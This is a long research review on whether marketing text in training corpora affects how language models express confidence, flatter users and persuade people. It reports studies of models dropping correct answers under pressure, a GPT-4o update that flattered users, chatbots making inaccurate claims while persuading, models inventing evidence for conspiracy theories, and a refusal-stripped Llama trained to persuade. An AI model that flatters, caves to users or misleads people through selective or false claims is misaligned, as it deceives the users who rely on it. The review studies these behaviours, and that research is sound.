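In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) looked for the training data behind the confidence percentages that models give. For each answer, they retrieved ten training examples that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a confidence score. They then estimated which of these examples would push the model's parameters most strongly towards producing the score it gave.

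In OLMo2-7B, an open model, examples about the subject usually influenced the model's stated confidence more than examples about being confident did. They had more influence in 1.42 comparisons for each one in which they had less. In the larger OLMo2-13B, that ratio was only 0.78, so that model's stated confidence seems to depend more on text about being confident than on text about the subject. The pattern may come from pretraining, because post-training generally did not change which group had more influence.

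If this is right, a model could learn a confident tone from mattress sales pages and use it when discussing kidney disease. But Xia and colleagues didn't retrain a model with examples removed, or sort the examples by whether the writer was selling something. Their estimates also cover only the twenty examples that a word search retrieved for each of the two training stages.

How confident a model sounds is an unreliable guide to its accuracy in any case. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that the accuracy of answers containing the same phrase of confidence varied considerably from one set of questions to another. If a model's "fairly certain" answers are right 80% of the time on history questions, a user can't assume the same for medicine.

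Even before post-training, the percentages a model states can be far less well calibrated than its underlying probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. For the base models, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.06 when the researchers read confidence from the token probabilities, and about 0.39 when they asked for a percentage. Base models are not trained to follow such requests, which probably explains some of the gap. Still, the results show that a model can learn accurate probabilities from its corpus without learning to put them into words.

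Opt-outs probably have little effect on models' general tone, since they hardly change the share of persuasive text in the whole corpus. Tone could shift much more on subjects where sellers write most of the pages, if models learn a separate tone for each subject.

### What post-training does

The effect of post-training on confidence is much better documented. OpenAI's 2023 calibration charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and that the match was visibly worse after reinforcement learning.

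Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same in newer open models. When they measured confidence using token probabilities, post-training and the chat format together raised the average ECE from about 0.06 to 0.22, even though accuracy improved by nearly 5 points. Post-training accounted for most of the increase. The chat format added a little, apparently because models assign too much confidence to their own answers. Depending on the method, average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the researchers presented an answer as the model's own than when the same answer came from the user.

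Some kinds of post-training harm calibration more than others. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained only to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated, while a version also trained on people's preferences between answers was badly miscalibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a paper on detecting models' errors, attributes the difference to what each method optimises. Imitation keeps a model's probabilities close to the frequencies in its data, while reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the highest reward.

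Training that rewards a model only for being right leads to overconfidence. Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time. A model that gives the answers in those proportions is right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases, while a model that always answers A is right in 60%. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, even though it is right only 60% of the time. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) calls overconfidence a structural consequence of this kind of training.

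Developers can avoid the problem by rewarding something else. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models learned to forecast the probability of random events. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, pushed the forecasts to extremes and gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.24. Two other methods stayed below 0.01, and so did GRPO once the researchers removed one normalising step.

Common tests also encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such tests, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits doubt. The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. With a threshold of 90%, the deduction is 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure would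 lose a point on average by answering and should decline.

### Confidence in 2026 models

Some recent models are much better calibrated than this history suggests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a percentage confidence with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103 (lower is better). A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Random guessing with 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite last at 0.367.

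Google doesn't publish its training corpora, but two Gemini models from the same generation probably learned from much of the same web text. If so, the large gap between them comes mostly from size and later training. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question, which suggests that web text doesn't inevitably make models overconfident.

The type of question matters just as much. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, while several models in an earlier group were overconfident by more than 20 points. A version of the same model did far worse at predicting its own success in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to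 choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The table covers the 87 problems that were clearly stated and still open.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

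The model solved nine open conjectures, but its estimates implied that it would solve about 54. Its expected calibration error was 0.51. The estimates were still somewhat informative, since a solved problem had a higher estimate than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. The model often treated a plausible way of simplifying a problem as a complete proof.

A model can be extremely overconfident about conjectures in geometric analysis, a subject with no marketing, so persuasive text can't explain overconfidence in general. It could still explain errors on subjects where sellers outnumber experts, but none of these tests covers such a subject.

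Post-training could also magnify the effect of a change in the corpus. Suppose sellers wrote 40 pages claiming that a supplement works, experts wrote 50 claiming that it doesn't, and 10 other pages express uncertainty. At the withdrawal rates used above, the share of pages claiming it works rises from 40% to 54%, and the share claiming it doesn't falls from 50% to 32%, so the most common answer changes from no to yes. If reward training then pushes the model towards its most likely answer, a moderate change in the pages would switch the model from a confident no to a confident yes.

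A developer could prevent this by rewarding the correct answer, but only if someone knows it. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training already reduces some errors that models learn from their corpora, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Those errors are well known, and fact-checkers have dealt with them for years, but a new supplement that no doctor has studied is unlikely to appear in any set of test questions.

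### The experiment nobody has run

No published study has varied the share of persuasive text in a corpus and measured calibration. The closest study is *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026), which compares models trained on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference works. Some mixtures took their web text from RefinedWeb, and others from FineWeb-Edu, whose filter removes more than half of promotional text. If promotional text harmed calibration, the FineWeb-Edu models should have been better calibrated than the RefinedWeb models.

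The results were inconsistent. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.68 to −0.12 in models with 240 million parameters, but rose by 0.16 in models with a billion. On science questions, it fell slightly at both sizes. The filter also removes many other kinds of text, so these differences can't be attributed to advertising.

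The measure is also a poor substitute for ECE. Fan, Paparas and colleagues correlated a model's average confidence on each test with its accuracy on that test. A model that is 30 percentage points too confident on every test would still show a perfect correlation.

They also checked whether the pretraining mixtures that produced the most confident base models still did so after training on example answers. The correlation between confidence before and after this training was about 0.7 for the smaller models and 0.4 for the larger ones, so the mixture's influence persisted but was weaker in the larger models. None of the models went through reinforcement learning, which might weaken that influence further.

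A direct test would need several hundred invented supplements, so that no model could already know about them. Researchers would decide that 30% of them work, then write expert pages that report the truth and sellers' pages that always claim the supplement works. They would train copies of one model on the same general corpus plus these pages, with none, 9% or 55% of the expert pages replaced by neutral text. To separate the effect of tone from that of content, they would write the sellers' pages in two versions, one saying "proven to work" and the other "may help".

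They would then measure the ECE of each copy's token probabilities and stated percentages, and count the hedges in its answers. The test should include questions on unrelated subjects, such as geography. If models are calibrated to their corpora, removing expert pages should increase their confidence that the supplements work, but not the accuracy of their answers. If tone spreads, copies trained on text with phrases like "proven to work" should also sound more certain about geography.

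If the researchers repeated the measurements after imitation training and again after reinforcement learning, they would see how much of the difference remains in a finished assistant. The copies might all become equally overconfident, and their ECEs could then look similar even if their answers about the supplements still differed. The researchers would therefore need to report which answer each copy gave as well as how sure it was.

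## Does persuasive text make models sycophantic?

A user tells a chatbot that magnesium has cured her insomnia, so she plans to stop taking the sleeping pills her doctor prescribed. If the chatbot agreed that magnesium cures insomnia, it would be agreeing with a mistaken view. If it praised her for taking charge of her health, it would be flattering her. Calling magnesium "a gentle, natural path to restful nights" would only be promotional, since the chatbot could say the same to someone with no opinion about it. These faults may have different causes, so it matters which one a study measures.

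### How to measure each fault

Agreement is the easiest form of sycophancy to measure. In tests that Perez and colleagues published in 2022, an invented user gives a short biography, states a view on politics, philosophy or language research, and asks the model to choose between two options. A model that ignores the user's view should match it about half the time. Other tests use questions with a correct answer. The user either suggests a wrong answer when asking or objects after the model answers correctly, and researchers count how often the model agrees with the user.

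ELEPHANT, a test of flattery, uses requests for personal advice, including Reddit posts by people who ask whether they behaved badly. A language model judges whether each reply comforts the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the assumptions behind the question. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran the test on three open models. The finished assistants offered comfort in 61% to 89% of their replies to general requests for advice, compared with 19% of human replies.

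Promotional tone has no standard test. Researchers could count stock phrases or rate commercial bias, as Idahl and colleagues did, but neither method would show whether a model flatters its users.

### What sales pages could teach

Sales and public relations writers address readers warmly, treat their wishes as reasonable and seldom tell them they are wrong. The magnesium shop assures visitors that they deserve a good night's sleep, and it thanks every reviewer for the kind words. A model trained on many such pages may learn this as a normal way to address people.

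This argument has two problems. Sellers affirm what readers want, but they often try to change what readers believe ("Think your mattress is fine? Think again"), so their pages should teach flattery more than agreement. And the doctors' review of magnesium trials never addresses the reader, so losing it wouldn't remove an example of how to disagree with someone. Forums and question-and-answer sites supply more of those examples, because people there correct each other constantly. If the corpus does affect sycophancy, losing Stack Overflow answers may matter more than losing medical journals.

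### What people reward

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that developers train chatbots on what people like, and people like chatbots that agree with them. Advertising plays no part in this explanation. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested whether people prefer agreement, using pairs of replies for which Anthropic had recorded people's preferences. The researchers described each pair using 23 features and fitted a regression to predict which reply people chose. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as good as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Other things being equal, people preferred replies that matched the user's beliefs.

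Training on such preferences amplifies a tendency the base model already has. In the usual setup, it multiplies the odds of a reply by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the extra reward the reply earns and $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. If sycophantic replies make up 10% of a base model's output and this factor is 7, training raises their share to 44%. If persuasive text had raised the starting share to 20%, the same training would raise it to 64%. The corpus can therefore affect how sycophantic a model becomes even if raters are the main cause.

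*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that RLHF increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the base model's high-reward replies. Its proposed remedy prevents RLHF from raising sycophancy above the base model's level, but would leave in place any sycophancy the base model had learned from its training data.

Raters may deserve somewhat less blame for sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three human preference datasets and found that the preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

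The best-known case involves GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released an update to it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI said the changes weakened its main reward signal (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). Some testers had found the model slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but the company went ahead because users in trials had rated it favourably.

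According to OpenAI, changing a chatbot's training rewards was enough to make it much more flattering, so no change in the web was needed. The episode doesn't explain the milder sycophancy that chatbots showed before and after it.

### What base models do

Base models have had no preference training, so they offer the best test of what the corpus contributes, but early results conflicted. Perez and colleagues reported that large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions, and that preference training neither increased nor removed this tendency. The blogger nostalgebraist then ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's base models. In a rerun reported in the comments on *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size*, davinci and davinci-002 agreed with the user 57% and 53% of the time, where 50% is neutral. The Anthropic model that Perez and colleagues started from may already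 have learned to imitate a polite assistant, which would explain some of the difference.

Much of the remaining conflict comes from treating two behaviours as one. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions. They measured how firmly a model holds its answer by its lead over the answer that a user suggests:

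$$\text{lead} = \log \frac{p(\text{model's answer})}{p(\text{suggested answer})}.$$

A suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" reduces the lead of the model's original answer over B, and the model can switch to B only if that lead disappears. Suggestions moved every base model toward the suggested answer, and a professor's claim moved each one more than a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 such comparisons, the claim that had the larger effect before post-training also had the larger effect afterward. Deference to a claim in the prompt therefore seems to come from pretraining.

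Not all of this deference is sycophancy. Giving weight to a professor's opinion is sensible, and the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which does not endorse any answer, had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

When the user responded to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers, while models trained as assistants dropped more than half of their low-confidence correct answers. When the user suggested a different answer, several assistants gave up even their highest-confidence answers nearly every time.

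Losing expert text could make models more sycophantic even if they don't pick up sycophantic habits from sales text. Suppose a model gives 80% probability to "the evidence for magnesium is weak" and 20% to "magnesium works", a lead of 1.39 in log odds. If a user's remark that they believe in magnesium lowers the lead by 1, the model still gives the right answer. Now suppose expert and persuasive pages leave the corpus at the rates at which highly rated news outlets and shops, respectively, block GPTBot. If the model's probabilities match the proportions in its corpus, its lead falls to 0.63, and the same remark changes its answer.

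This arithmetic is harder to apply to real assistants, because Yao and colleagues found that post-training made an answer's lead over the alternatives two to twenty times larger. A large lead also makes wrong answers harder to correct, so a model that seldom changes its answer isn't necessarily less sycophantic.

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute more of the sycophancy to post-training. They tested seven kinds of misleading cue on five model families. In four families, the base model switched to the wrong answer 0.2% to 4% as often as the finished assistant. These are raw counts, so a base model that answered fewer questions correctly without the cue also had fewer chances to switch. The exception was the base version of Qwen2.5, which switched 5,580 times, compared with about 3,680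 for its assistant. Qwen's developers had used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed, although they couldn't test it.

If so, testing a base model no longer isolates what models learn from human writing, because its training data may already contain the habits of earlier chatbots.

### When sycophancy appears

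Following a model through training can show which data make it more sycophantic. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 saved versions of models from 30 lines of development. They gave each one a short moral story, wrote the model's verdict for it, and then had a user disagree. Because models sometimes change their verdicts anyway, they subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed after a neutral remark from the rate after disagreement.

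At the end of the first stage of pretraining, a user's disagreement made OLMo 3 7B, an open model, 24 percentage points more likely to reverse its answer. The developers then introduced a new data mixture that included instructions, and the effect reached 59 points within 2,000 training steps. In Apertus, the Swiss model, the effect stayed low throughout pretraining and rose from 10 to 27 points when the developers trained the model on example answers. K2-Horizon, another open model, already gave in to users' disagreement in its earliest available version.

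These results suggest that sycophancy comes from text in which someone answers a request, rather than from advertising. But the new OLMo mixture also contained other material, so the timing doesn't prove that instructions caused the rise.

Yang and colleagues used three kinds of test to compare stages of training. The table averages the scores for SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

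| Test | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agreeing with opinions | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Flattery and related habits (ELEPHANT) | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Nearly all the increase in flattery came from training on example answers, and preference training added almost nothing. But chatbots that had been through preference training wrote many of those examples, so the flattery may have originally come from human raters. The base models' ELEPHANT scores are unreliable because fewer than half of their replies were coherent enough to score.

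One part of the ELEPHANT score seems to come from pretraining. In their coherent replies to general requests for advice, the base models accepted the user's assumptions more than 90% of the time, compared with 63% for people. Training on text whose writers seldom question their readers' assumptions could produce this. Sales pages fit that description, but so do recipes and most news reports.

Yang and colleagues found that base models often dropped correct answers, which seems to contradict Yao and colleagues' finding that they mostly kept them. The different results probably come from the objections used. Yang and colleagues' objections always named a wrong answer and sometimes cited an invented study to support it, which gave the model a claim to defer to.

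Preference training can still make a model much more sycophantic. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3 on questions it could answer correctly and then challenged it, for example by telling it to admit its mistake. The model gave in 12% of the time before preference training and 32% after.

The researchers traced most of the rise in sycophancy to pairs of replies in which a large Qwen model had written the preferred reply and a small one the rejected reply. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give way under pressure. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected replies lowered it to 0.6%. Yet the researchers found no example in the data of a model giving way to a user.

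Text that looks neutral can therefore make a model sycophantic, so the absence of obvious flattery in a corpus of marketing doesn't show that it is safe to train on. But the effect depended on the contrast between preferred and rejected replies. When Blank and colleagues trained the model only to imitate the preferred replies, sycophancy rose less than half as much. Pretraining also works by imitation and has no rejected text to learn from.

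### Scoring marketing text for sycophancy

Researchers could check the training text directly by using persona vectors, a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. As a model reads or writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a trait such as sycophancy corresponds roughly to a direction among them. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted the method to base models. To score marketing text, researchers could proceed as follows:

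1. Describe one character who agrees with everybody and another who gives honest opinions, and have a base model continue a scene about each.
2. Keep the continuations that a judge model rates as coherent and true to the character.
3. Average the activations for each character and subtract the honest average from the sycophantic one. The result is the persona vector.
4. Add the vector to the model's activations while it writes, to check that this makes it more sycophantic.
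5. Have the model read sellers' pages and experts' pages on the same topics, and average the activations over each page.
6. Give each page the score

$$s = (\bar{a} - \mu) \cdot \hat{v},$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the page's average activation, $\mu$ is the average over all the text, and $\hat{v}$ is the persona vector scaled to length 1. A positive score means that the page activates the sycophancy direction more than average text does.

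Yang and colleagues scored training data in this way, using a vector from each finished model, but did not score marketing text separately. In OLMo 3, Common Crawl pages averaged −0.081, scientific papers −0.075 and Wikipedia −0.096, while the example answers used in post-training averaged +0.052. Web text, including adverts, scored about the same as scientific papers. But adverts are a minority of Common Crawl, so they could score high without raising its average much.

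Even a high score for adverts would be hard to interpret. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consisted of maths problems about invented people, such as a farmer called Mr Johnson who weighs his cows. High-scoring texts tended to contain named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", neither of which makes a text sycophantic. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used persona vectors to compare two ways of writing training text about the same false facts. Of the eight traits measured, only sycophancy distinguished the two for every fact, but it was also the hardest to interpret as a sign of misbehaviour.

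Cheerful sales pages might therefore score highly for their vocabulary alone. Researchers could allow for this by rewriting some sales pages in a dry tone and some expert pages in a cheerful one before scoring them. They would then need to train separate copies of a model on high-scoring and low-scoring pages and test how each copy responds to users. Personality questionnaires would be a poor substitute, because their scores were erratic when Xing and colleagues trained models on popular posts.

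Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a usable sycophancy vector after only 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining, and vectors from early in pretraining still worked on the finished assistant. A model that learns sycophancy this early probably doesn't need a special source for it. If so, closing medical journals to crawlers would neither create nor remove the trait, though it could still affect how readily the model shows it.

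### Why chatbots sound like brochures

Wikipedia's editors list promotional language in their guide to the signs of AI writing. AI-written articles often describe towns as "nestled" in "breathtaking" landscapes and say they have a "rich cultural heritage", even though nobody asked for promotional text. Tourist boards and hotels write this way, so models almost certainly learned the phrases from the web.

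It is less clear why chatbots use promotional language in encyclopaedia articles. A base model given the first half of a neutral article should continue in a neutral style, because neutral articles in its training data usually stay neutral. If a finished assistant writes promotionally instead, post-training is the more likely cause, perhaps because raters like lively prose. Studies that trace promotional tone to either pre-training or post-training are hard to find. The cheerful words in the high-scoring post-training data are weak evidence at most, since they are more polite than promotional.

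Open models make this fairly easy to test. Researchers could have the OLMo 3 model from each training stage continue the same few hundred articles about towns, then count the promotional phrases it adds. If the base model's text was already promotional, they could train another base model without product pages and press releases to see whether the promotional language disappeared.

Whatever the cause, the promotional tone can return to the training data through Wikipedia. Editors there miss some AI-written passages, and the next crawl collects them as part of a source that quality filters favour. A later model could then learn promotional language from Wikipedia even if its developer had removed every advertisement from the data.

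## Does persuasive text make models better at persuading?

Finding out whether a chatbot persuades people requires an experiment. A chatbot can write like a brochure without changing anyone's mind, and it can flatter a user and agree with everything she believes, which also leaves her opinions unchanged.

### Measuring a change of mind

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement such as "magnesium tablets improve sleep" from 0 to 100. One group then reads an argument for the statement or discusses it with a chatbot, while a control group reads or discusses something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again. Researchers can estimate the effect with the regression

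$$y_{\text{after}} = \alpha + \tau T + \beta\, y_{\text{before}} + \varepsilon,$$

where $T$ is 1 for people who met the argument and 0 for the control group, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The persuasive effect is $\tau$. If the first group's average rises from 50 to 62 and the control group's from 50 to 52, the effect is about 10 points.

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had one group read political arguments by GPT-4 and a control group read neutral texts. Average agreement rose by 0.055 in the first group and 0.056 in the control group, on the study's scale. People often change their answers when asked twice, so without the control group, GPT-4 would have looked slightly persuasive.

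Many studies measure how persuasive a text's language seems, which is easier than measuring whether it persuades people. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) asked people which of two short texts used more persuasive language, and by how much. The researchers state that these ratings don't show whether the persuasion succeeds.

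In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) labelled the persuasion techniques that chatbots used in simulated everyday conversations when nobody had told them to persuade. All but three of the 7,657 replies contained at least one technique. The most common was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 69% of chatbot replies and 23% of human replies to the same Reddit posts. But any reasoned answer appeals to logic, and the researchers didn't test whether the replies changed anyone's mind.

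### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), measured attitudes directly in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. In most conditions, a chatbot argued for an assigned position in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

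The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect, in points on a 100-point scale. For comparison, chatbots given only a basic instruction to be persuasive moved people by 8.3 points relative to the control group.

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in pretraining | +1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 |
| Reward model chooses the replies (Llama models) | +2.3 |
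| Reward model chooses the replies (commercial models) | +0.6 |
| Training on successful conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, not clearly above zero |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Personalisation | +0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the gap between them comes from post-training. That gap is larger than the 3.2 points Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing. Personalisation, which many people fear most, added less than one point with every method the researchers tried. They gave the model a person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age and party.

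The reward model was a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked one. With the reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model persuaded people about as well as the older GPT-4o.

Conversations with two of OpenAI's models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages by the same models. This is a reason for caution in applying the results to web pages, which are more like messages than conversations.

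### Facts, accurate or not

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the chatbots eight instructions, including to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values and to listen first. Chatbots told to use facts and evidence were the most persuasive. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion.

The same changes often made the claims less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts lowered its accuracy from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive conditions, chatbots made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. People therefore received about 15 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones per conversation, instead of about 5 and 1.

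The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims. Telling a large Llama model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims also did not predict extra persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

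*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that volume matters. Its chatbots were 4.6 points more persuasive than elite competitive debaters. When the researchers limited the chatbot to the debaters' typing speed and message length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it lost its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching since the first comparison.

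Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims they made explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Listeners' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were false.

The chatbots also used fewer words expressing certainty, such as "undoubtedly", than the human persuaders did. Their advantage therefore did not come from an emphatic sales style, which counts against the idea that a model becomes persuasive by picking up the tone of advertising.

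Facts do not always make a model more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), instructing models to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less persuasive. People can also change their attitudes without acting on them, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured petition signatures and donations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fact-heavy conversations are less effective at getting people to act politically. But in their own experiment, a chatbot that described what donations achieve raised much more for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did.

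The effects fade as well. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the chatbots' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Misleading people with true statements

Marketing is often accurate but selective, so the most relevant test is whether a model can mislead people without false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. (There was no control group, because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change in one.)

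The researchers then told the model to use only accurate claims. The effect of arguing for the theory fell to 4.6 points, while the effect of arguing against it was still 11.0. Part of the fall came from conversations in which the model would not argue for the theory. When it did try, the effect was 64% of what it had been before.

The remaining effect came largely from paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The chatbot emphasised suggestive facts and left out the context, as the magnesium shop does.

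In a later experiment, the researchers allowed newer models to invent evidence. Of the three that argued for a conspiracy theory, the one with the lowest share of false claims raised belief the most. About 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's claims were false, and it raised belief by 23.2 points. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share, 89%, and raised belief the least, by 16.1 points. Grok 4 was between them on both measures, with 82% of its claims false. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

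### What adverts don't show

If persuasion depends on knowing what works, models can learn little about it from ordinary marketing text, because adverts on web pages rarely appear with their results. Khandelwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large Content And Behavior Models To Understand, Simulate, And Optimize Content* that developers strip likes, shares and replies from web text before training on it. A model trained on sales emails learns how people write them, but not which ones recipients opened.

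Marketers themselves are often wrong about what will work. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, examined more than 1,000 adverts from a large company and found that the amount its marketers spent on an advert was only weakly related to its success. The web's marketing text is therefore a mixture of hits and flops. Pretraining on two adverts, A and B, raises

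$$\log p(A) + \log p(B),$$

and this sum is the same whichever advert sold more.

Singh and colleagues used likes on Twitter as the missing results. They collected 180 million tweets from company accounts and made 1.57 million pairs. In most pairs, the tweets came from the same account within 45 days and had similar content, but one had clearly more likes. Suppose the magnesium shop posts "Magnesium, now 20% off" and gets 12 likes, then posts "Awake at 3 a.m. again?" about the same offer and gets 240. The shop's followers and the product haven't changed, so the wording is the most likely reason for the difference, whereas a raw count of likes would mostly reflect how famous each company is.

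GPT-4 picked the more popular tweet in a pair 52% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on such pairs was right 77% to 81% of the time. Much of the gain came from training on any data about how tweets performed, since a version trained on single tweets with their like counts reached 76% to 78%.

The pairs mattered more for writing. Based on the scores, tweets by the model trained on pairs would beat the other version's about 64% of the time. The judge was another model trained on the same collection of tweets, so it may have favoured writing that resembled its training data. Likes are also a poor measure of persuasion. People may like a tweet because it is funny or because they already love the brand, and nobody asked them whether the tweets had changed their minds.

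Web text may carry a faint version of the same signal, because companies copy slogans that sell and drop the rest. With enough marketing in a model's training data, the successful slogans would then appear more often. This effect would be hard to separate from the other reasons some phrases are common.

### Training on persuasive arguments

Dalmiere and colleagues tested training on persuasive text with real changes in attitude. They started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose refusals had been removed and trained it in three stages:

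1. The model learned to write pages from conspiracy websites.
2. It learned to write arguments for given claims, from a collection that Anthropic had published.
3. It learned from pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed people's minds more. This is a form of preference optimisation.

The researchers kept a copy of the model after each stage. They randomly assigned 835 American adults to read texts by one of these copies, texts by GPT-4 or neutral texts, on ten political issues. All the models' texts were personalised.

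| Texts | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.056 |
| Model after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| Model after training on arguments | 0.178 |
| Model after preference optimisation | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Training on arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with conspiracy training alone. Preference optimisation added only 0.03 standard deviations, but groups of about 175 people are too small to rule out a gain of around 0.2.

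This experiment comes closest to showing that persuasive text makes a model more persuasive, but the format of the training text could also explain the result. Conspiracy training taught the model to continue web pages, while the second stage taught it to write a short argument for a given claim, which is what the test required. Dry, balanced essays in the same format might have helped too, but no group was trained on them.

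The GPT-4 result also needs to be replicated. GPT-4 was ahead of the neutral texts by 0.10 to 0.15 in a supplementary analysis, which is hard to reconcile with nearly identical averages. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister the study (publicly record their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data), which they describe as an oversight.

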